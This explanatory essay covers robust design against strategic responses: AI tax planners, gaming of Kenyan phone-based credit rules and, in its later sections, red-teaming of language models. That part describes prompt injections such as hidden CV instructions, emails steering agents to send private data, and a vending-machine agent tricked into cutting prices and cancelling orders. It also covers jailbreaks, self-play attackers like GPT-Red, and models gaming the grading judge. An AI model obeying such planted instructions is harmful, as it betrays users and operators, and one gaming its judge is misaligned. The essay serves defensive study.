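The workers first learned to earn a living without taxes. The planner then started learning while the workers kept adapting. It could set tax rates only up to 10% at first, and this limit rose gradually to 100%. High and erratic taxes early in training would have made useful work look unprofitable before the workers had learned how to respond.

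All four workers used the same neural network, so each interacted with copies of itself that had different skills and starting positions. The planner was trained jointly with the workers but had its own goal and information. The planner and workers can all gain when the economy produces more, so the minimax guarantee does not apply.

Joint training was still necessary because, if the workers had kept fixed habits, the planner would have learned that high taxes raise money without discouraging anyone from working.

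### Gains over a standard tax formula

Zheng's team compared their planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on the next coin earned at a given income as

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the value society places on an extra coin for people above that income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. The number α is higher when many people earn about that income and few earn more. The elasticity e measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. If G is 0.2 and α is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

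In the 2020 experiments, the planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11%.

A later version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), first checked the planner in an economy where each of 100 workers makes a single decision. The Saez formula is optimal there in theory, and the planner learned almost the same taxes. In the full economy with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 12% on equality times productivity, and by 8% on a measure that averages the workers' well-being and gives poorer workers more weight. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%.

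This was a demanding comparison because the researchers had searched for the elasticity that made the formula perform best. The best value was about 3, while a standard estimate from the simulated incomes was 0.87. They attribute much of the mismatch to trade. A higher tax on the best builder's income makes that worker buy less wood and stone, which lowers prices and reduces the earnings of workers in much lower brackets. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else.

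### How the workers avoided tax

The workers also learned to avoid tax, which nobody had programmed them to do. High earners alternated between years of high and low income. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 50 + 20 = 70.

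This works only if rates fall at higher incomes, as they did in parts of both the planner's schedule and the Saez formula's. Zheng and colleagues did not see it under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income.

This trick depends on moving income between years, so a model with a single tax year could not have revealed it. The planner's taxes still gave the best results, but the avoidance continued. The planner could change only the yearly rates, while a real government could also tax people on their average income over several years, which would remove the benefit of shifting income between years.

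The 2021 version argues that the method escapes the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past data can change when policy does. This is true inside the simulation, where workers adapt to every new tax, but their skills, preferences and possible actions are still assumptions. The simulated workers cannot hide income, move abroad or hire an accountant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise says that the planner's advantage depends on people having no responses outside the modelled actions, and on the choice of welfare measure.

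### People in the simulated economy

Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the planner's tax schedules on people in the US recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Groups of four played a version of the game in four five-minute rounds, each under a different tax system, in random order. Each person received $5 per session plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

The researchers fixed the tax schedule in advance, so people never faced a planner that was still learning. They also removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. People earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

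In the first batch of games, with 58 participants, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In the second batch, with 57 participants, it significantly beat all three alternatives on a measure of well-being that gives poorer players more weight. The schedule worked reasonably well with people, but its 16% lead on equality times productivity, the measure it had trained for, did not carry over to these games. The researchers left out 14 of the 125 games because total production was very low, often after connection problems. Taxes can also affect production, so leaving out these games could have influenced the comparison.

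Unlike the simulated workers, people also blocked one another from reaching wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners. This lowered scores and made the results vary widely from game to game.

Blocking was also possible in the original simulation, since workers could not walk through each other's houses. The simulated workers had little reason to block, because they could profit by trading. Without trade, a player loses no supplier by blocking someone. Zheng's team thought the lack of trade was part of the explanation, along with a common human intuition that guarding resources pays. Training new simulated workers without trade would have shown whether they also learned to block.

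People in the experiment had little time to game the tax. Each tax year lasted 30 seconds, and the schedule changed after every game. Real taxpayers have a year to plan and can pay for advice.

### Planning for people who respond imperfectly

A planner trained with one set of simulated workers may come to rely on the particular way they respond. As in Diplomacy, the people affected by a rule may settle into one of several equilibria, and some will not do what is best for them. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, therefore trained the planner for the worst response that is still plausible:

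max over policies p ( min over responses r in R(p) of welfare(p, r) )

R(p) contains every pattern of behaviour in which no one could gain more than a set amount by being the only person to change strategy. Raising that amount covers people who make bigger mistakes, or whose goals differ more from what the planner assumed.

In the pass-mark example, suppose people may make choices that leave them up to 2 worse off than their best option. With the mark at 60, faking would leave a person with a true score of 48 worse off by 2 and a person with a true score of 52 better off by only 2, so anyone between 48 and 52 might or might not fake. To be sure of excluding everyone below 50, a designer has to raise the mark to just above 62. Some qualified people with true scores up to about 54 may then choose not to fake, and they will fail.

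Finding the worst plausible response is intractable in general, but Zhao and colleagues proved that one can approximate it efficiently in a class called smooth games. In their practical version, simulated taxpayers learn to lower the planner's score, and training penalises them if they give up more than the allowance to do it. In the AI Economist's simulation, tax policies trained this way improved welfare by up to 15%, even with imperfectly rational taxpayers that the planner had not encountered in training. These taxpayers were also learning programs, so the result does not show whether the allowance covers the mistakes real people make.

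If R(p) includes every possible response, the designer is treating everyone as an enemy, which can make the system less accurate. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured this loss in image recognition. They trained a classifier for ten kinds of object on images altered to cause mistakes, a method called adversarial training. It then labelled 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1% for a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

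Most of the attacks the classifier was prepared for would be useless to an attacker with a particular aim. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic by altering road signs gains more from making a speed limit sign look like a stop sign than from making it look like a similar speed limit. The classifier was right 45.5% of the time against an attacker who could benefit from any mistake, and 69.9% of the time on average against one who wanted a particular wrong answer for each kind of object.

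Ehrenberg and colleagues then trained classifiers against a limited set of possible aims. These classifiers resisted attackers with such aims much better than the fully adversarial classifiers did, and were generally more accurate on unaltered images. The designer may guess the aims wrongly, but they are often easier to guess for eligibility rules than for images. Nearly everyone who applies for a loan wants approval, so a lender has little need to defend against people who are trying to be rejected.

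### Measuring the response in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a field experiment in which they paid people to change their behaviour and measured what happened, instead of simulating people's responses. They first reported it in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders use an app to track how people use their phones and decide how much to lend them. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have a reason to game these apps. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

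The researchers built an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. In some weeks, participants could use their phones as usual. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

They assumed that changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person (c/2) × d². At a price of b per action, the person gains b × d − (c/2) × d², which is highest when

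d = b / c

The estimated c was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A price of one shilling would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but 2 extra calls. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple totals.

Some people found it easier than others to change their behaviour, and those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. A designer therefore can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same expected change from everyone's total. A large number of texts might mean that someone normally sends many texts or that they are good at gaming the rule. The researchers' method chooses the weights that should predict best after people have responded, which usually means relying less on behaviours that are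 easy to change.

The rules for identifying people with high incomes show the effect. These are the shillings that each rule added or subtracted per action:

| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |
| Call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings in a week if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income or high intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned the standard or the robust rule and either kept it secret or disclosed it. Disclosure meant showing people the formula, along with a calculator for working out what they would earn. The table gives the typical error across all the characteristics, which is the gap in dollars between what the rule paid people and what their true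 characteristics called for:

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody responded | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it kept the increase to 9.3%. The robust rule's 51-cent advantage under disclosure was statistically significant. For the income challenge alone, the advantage was 19 cents, which could easily have been due to chance.

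Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence, so even the best rule was a poor guide to who deserved the money. The model also overestimated how much people would game the standard rule. It predicted an error of $7.78 when people knew the rule, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule, $4.02, was close.

Secrecy protected both rules quite well, but people had only a week at a time to guess what the app rewarded. They changed the relevant behaviours in the rewarded direction only 38.5% of the time when the rule was secret, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. Nobody faced a secret rule for a characteristic after seeing a disclosed one, according to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to learn, and a lender cannot stop borrowers from sharing what they find.

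### Simulating people or measuring them

The Kenyan rule kept its advantage when people responded to it, while the AI Economist's schedule lost its lead over the Saez formula on the measure it was trained to optimize. This does not prove that measurement is better, because the standard rule in Kenya ignored gaming, whereas the Saez formula already allows for people's responses and is harder to beat. Setting taxes is also a more difficult problem, because taxpayers affect one another through trade.

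Measurement has an advantage over simulation when designers do not know which tricks people will use. In Kenya, paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, about four for every extra shilling, possibly to ask friends to call them. A simulation would include this trick only if its designers had given the simulated phone owners friends who answer such requests. The experiment measured the trick's effect on the number of calls without anyone having to anticipate it.

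But an experiment shows only what participants do in the time available and for the money offered. Few people will buy 30 SIM cards for a few dollars a week. The effort a behavior takes can also change after it is measured. If someone releases an app that sends texts automatically, the estimated effort of sending a text will be far too high.

Simulation can explore such possibilities before a rule comes into force, as long as the designers include the necessary actions. The simulated workers learned to save tax by shifting income over ten tax years, which would take a decade to observe in real life. Simulation can also test thousands of tax codes, which a government cannot try out on its citizens.

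The two methods can be combined by giving simulated people costs and habits measured from real ones, much as human-regularised self-play keeps a program close to human play. Zheng and colleagues recommended calibrating future simulations with real data. Even rough estimates might help. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to various prices, and the guesses correlated only loosely (0.30) with the costs measured by experiment. In the researchers' model, a rule for income based on these guesses achieved about 80% of the improvement gained from the measured costs, but the guesses did not improve the rule for intelligence.

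## Language models: training an attacker and defenders together

If an employer replaces its CV software with a language model, an applicant can use white type to hide a sentence telling the model how to rate her. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions, placed in material the model reads. It can work because the model receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and has to distinguish the parts it should follow.

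More is at stake when the model is an agent that reads email, browses the web and runs programs for its user. An instruction hidden in a web page might get the agent to send private files to a stranger or delete a folder. Developers therefore train models to rank the instructions they receive. The model maker's rules come first, then those of the company whose product uses the model, then the user's requests. Instructions found in web pages, emails and files carry no authority. An attack is called a direct injection when a user tries to override higher-ranking rules, and an indirect injection when the instruction is in somebody else's web page, email or file.

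Users can also jailbreak a model, which means disguising a request for harmful help, such as help with malicious software, so that the model answers when it should refuse. Defending against either kind of attack has a drawback similar to that of a high pass mark, since a suspicious model may turn away honest requests or ignore information its user needs.

### Why a fixed set of attacks falls behind

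Developers usually defend a model with adversarial training on attacks they have collected. These attacks come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, from language models, and from attacks on real products. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that these collections are small, so a model quickly learns their particular patterns and remains vulnerable to other attacks. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which people and automated methods broke published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

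A fixed test can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, on a set of known injections delivered through connected services, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9%, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1% and GPT-5.5 resisted practically all. But GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play, has found working attacks against all three models. GPT-5.5's near-perfect score resembles that of the rock-paper-scissors learner that beats its previous version every time.

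### One model playing both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a short request, either harmful or harmless. As attacker, the model disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious while keeping its purpose innocent. The same model then responds as defender. It can reason privately in each role, and the other role sees only the finished text. Separate classifiers decide whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused.

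The score has two main parts. The defender gains points for a harmless response and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the same score with the sign changed. If each part is worth 1 point, the results are:

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
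| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Answer with no harmful content | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If every request were harmful, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a bonus for preserving each request's original purpose, so that the defender keeps seeing both harmful and harmless requests.

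Liu and colleagues use the minimax guarantee to prove that a defender at equilibrium would be safe against every prompt. Suppose a judge rates responses from −1 to 1, with harmful ones below 0 and a bare refusal at 0. A defender that always refused would score 0 whatever the attacker wrote, so the game's value to the defender is at least 0. Therefore, no prompt can push an equilibrium defender's average rating below 0.

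Text suits this argument in one respect, because the attacker can write anything a person could type in a single message, whereas Claudico's training lacked bets that the professionals could make. But the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge labels a harmful response safe, the attacker gets no reward for finding it and the defender never learns to avoid it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and the attacker's bonus makes the training game differ slightly from the zero-sum game in the proof.

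Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 14 billion weights, using 14 safety benchmarks. In the best result, the rate of successful attacks fell by 95% compared with the same model before training, but this comparison does not isolate the benefit of self-play. They also report that the self-play models were substantially more robust than models trained only as defenders on a fixed set of attacks, a comparison that does isolate it.

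Self-play also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender drifted towards a few themes, whatever request it started from. The self-play attacker's prompts were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. Training only for the game could make the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the researchers added an option to also train it on good responses it had written itself.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained two separate models, an attacker and a defender, instead of one. Their method, AdvGRPO, has the attacker make several attempts at the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores the same, the attacker learns nothing, much like Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker when it lost every game. The team therefore trained the attacker alone before alternating training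 between the two models, which kept the defender from dominating.

Models whose safety training had been stripped out did not automatically make good attackers, which suggests that attacking is a skill a model has to learn. The trained attackers worked well on models they had not encountered in training, and the defenders became about as safe as those from competing methods while staying useful. But the attacks became less varied during training, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the defenders may be less robust to unfamiliar attacks as a result. The team also had to stop the models from gaming the judge, for example by giving no reward to a defender that answered an English request largely in another alphabet.

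### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red uses the same basic idea on a far larger scale, mainly for prompt injection. Wallace's team at OpenAI converted tasks they already used for training, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code, into places where an attacker could interfere. One round of training works like this:

1. The system picks a task and one of several defenders.
2. It picks a place for the attack, such as the body of an email the defender is about to read, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original content at that spot.
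3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, runs the defender on it, looks at what happened and revises. It can also write programs that produce variations. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
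6. Programs or language models score both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

For indirect injections, GPT-Red earns its reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender has to ignore the planted instruction and also finish the user's task, since otherwise it could stay safe by ignoring every email. If the defender resists the attack but fails the task, both sides do badly in that round, so the game is not zero-sum and the minimax guarantee does not apply.

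The other two kinds of attack are closer to a zero-sum game. In direct injections, a program can check whether the defender broke a rule, such as keeping a number secret, and one side's gain is often the other's loss. For harmful requests, a language model scores how close the response came to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it.

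Without the validity checks, the attacker could win by means that no outsider has, and the defender would waste training on impossible attacks. A real attacker might control part of a web page, but not the search tool that fetches it. GPT-Red may therefore alter only one tool response or a few files, and never the files that hold the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also limit an attack's length or require a certain format. For harmful requests, the checks reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have. They also reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and ask the defender to translate or reword it, because the answer would tell the user little that was new. Leaving real moves out of a simulation can also cause problems, as the children's game with the well showed.

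OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute on it as on the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The defenders included OpenAI's most robust past models, up to GPT-5.5.

GPT-Red finished its own training before generating attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on, according to *GPT‑Red* (2026), an announcement on OpenAI's website. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders trained together with GPT-Red. Its training on these attacks was closer to adversarial training than to self-play, since the attacker no longer learned from its failures. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for several previous models in the same way, so the two sides have taken turns over successive releases, as in the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go.

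### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on one narrow class of attack. An attacker facing one opponent can keep refining the kind of attack that has worked. Against several defenders with different strengths, an attack that beats one may fail against the next, so the attacker does better if it learns to test each defender for its weaknesses. AlphaStar's league used many players for a similar reason.

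Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to the defender it faced. They trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the others, so the attacker had tailored at least some of them to a particular defender.

A smaller experiment tested whether the attacker needed to learn. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model instructed to attack, a similar frozen model that could also test drafts on the defender, and a model that kept learning. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. That attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a new approach and fell as the defender learned to resist it.

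This pattern could have been a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To check, the team tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the attacker was gaining general skill. This is good evidence against simple cycling, although it comes from one kind of task. An attacker trained against frozen defenders did well mainly against those defenders.

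### GPT-Red and human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public contest in late 2025, in which contestants planted instructions to make AI agents do harmful things. The company rebuilt the scenarios on its own systems, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and people succeeded in 13%.

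Part of this gap exists because GPT-Red could run the defender on draft after draft, inspect each result and generate variations by program. Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better with the same testing tool as GPT-Red. Training as an attacker improved results further. In a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red kept solving the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stopped making progress. A fair comparison with people would give them the same feedback, the same number of attempts and enough time to use both.

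The human figure is also an average, and the team that won ten games in OpenAI's Dota trial showed that a few opponents can be much better than the rest. The scenarios were fixed in advance, so the attacker had to fill a given slot in a given task and could not choose which product to attack or how, as a person otherwise could. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

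GPT-Red has nevertheless found weaknesses that outsiders could have exploited. It discovered one new class of injection that works on a wide range of models, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found the same class independently at around the same time. Self-play is meant to harden a model against such attacks before other people discover them.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its attack on the real agent then achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal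 use, but an outsider with a good enough simulation of a company's agent could presumably practise in the same way.

### GPT-5.6 against its own trainer

Sol, the most capable of GPT-5.6's three sizes, failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The largest change was on the class of attack that GPT-Red had discovered, where the share of attacks resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

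A failure rate of 0.05% is one attempt in 2,000, but an attacker with a computer can make many attempts. If each one had an independent 0.05% chance, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Still, an attacker who finds something that works can keep using it until the developer notices.

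GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks that differed more from its training. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some sets of tasks out of training, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. The attacks were unusually hard, and grading errors made a score of 100% impossible on some tests. But real attackers will also look for the hard cases, so these figures probably show how the model would do against a determined attacker better than the 0.05% does.

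In these tests, GPT-Red could try drafts on the finished GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it had been trained against earlier models and was not trained further against this one. The equivalent of the test Tseng's team used in Go would be to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure how far the failure rate rises.

### Attacks that OpenAI did not generate

Wallace and colleagues also replayed the human attacks recorded in the 2025 contest. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them (one apparent failure was a grading mistake), so its resistance was not limited to machine-written attacks. But the contestants had designed their attacks for the models of 2025, without access to GPT-5.6. Someone with access could change a failed attack and try again.

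The security company Gray Swan has built a benchmark from more recent attacks. Results that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), are much less favorable to GPT-5.6. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Training with the finished GPT-Red made almost no difference on this benchmark, but GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison covers only the latest step. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0%, which suggests that the attacks were not simply too hard to resist.

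The three sizes of GPT-5.6 also come out in opposite orders on the two tests. The figures for GPT-Red's indirect attacks are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026):

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

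Of the three models, Luna looks the safest against GPT-Red but is the easiest to attack on the outside benchmark, Gray Swan. The way successful attacks are counted may explain some of this difference. A single attempt on Gray Swan succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20.0%, so Sol's failures are concentrated in certain scenarios. Luna's may be spread more widely. Even so, anyone choosing between the three models based on GPT-Red's results would have picked the one that did worst against other people's attacks.

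OpenAI's next large model did better on both kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the company continued the GPT-Red approach. The success rate of indirect attacks from GPT-Red fell from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's arenas of early 2026, success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. (Sol's figure differs from Anthropic's 20.0%, perhaps because the two companies used different selections of attacks.)

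Astra's results therefore better support the claim that this training carries over to attacks from outside. They do not show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red, because Astra is a more capable model and OpenAI changed other parts of its training. The improvement was also much larger against GPT-Red, about 18-fold compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks, although a rate per attempt and a rate over 15 attempts need not fall in proportion. Gray Swan's attacks were again recorded ones, collected months before Astra's release.

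### Outside testers with access to GPT-5.6

Outside groups attacked GPT-5.6 itself before its release, but the tests described in its system card concentrated on jailbreaks, mainly universal ones, which work on many different forbidden requests without changes. Four private organisations tested the model for over a month, starting in early June 2026, using both human experts and automated tools. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response and says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

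Over several rounds, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which tried to block those specific ones. The institute found universal jailbreaks for harmful cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

Unlike an ordinary attacker, both sets of testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and immediately see how the safety classifiers had labelled each attempt. The institute's testers also had the exact wording of the rules. The system card does not specify how much they did by hand, so this is not a clean test of people against a trained defence.

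The results do show that failing to find a working jailbreak by automated search is only weak evidence that none exists. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to look for universal jailbreaks by several automated methods. The best one it found succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but the institute was still finding new universal jailbreaks.

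This doesn't contradict the prompt injection results, because GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks. The prompt injection figures in the GPT-5.6 and Astra system cards come from automated attackers and recorded attacks. A harder test would resemble the match against Libratus. Skilled people would attack the current model for weeks, use what they learned from each attempt, and earn more for each weakness they found. Gray Swan's arenas already attract people who could take part.

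### Images, long conversations and refusals

Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training in three areas: images, attacks that build up over several messages, and jailbreaks. An image gives an attacker many more ways to place text where a model will read it. GPT-Red has generated convincing images for this purpose, but OpenAI plans broader training. A long conversation lets an attacker learn from each reply and build up to an attack gradually, so there are far more possible attacks to search through.

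The published scores fit this list. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted GPT-Red's single-message injections much better than GPT-5.5 did, but it was no better at resisting jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. A later version for ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), was also comparable to its predecessors on these jailbreaks. Self-play had improved resistance to the kinds of attack used in training, but the benefit did not automatically extend to other kinds. Astra did improve on long jailbreak attempts, including against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

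A model could also score well on all these tests by doing less of what users ask. OpenAI says in its announcement of GPT-Red that it tested for excessive refusal and that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected, but it gives no figures. There is some reason to believe this, because defenders earned a reward only if they completed the user's task. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 while handling harmful ones more safely.

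Tests of the model alone don't show how the filters around it affect users. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they hinder some honest users. Someone doing legitimate security work may find the product less useful even if the model itself has not become more cautious.

Protection outside the model can also stop attacks that training misses. Anthropic's products can scan incoming material for hidden instructions and separately block dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these two layers and never with them. A developer can also limit what an agent can do. If every payment needs the user's approval, an instruction hidden in an email cannot move money on its own.
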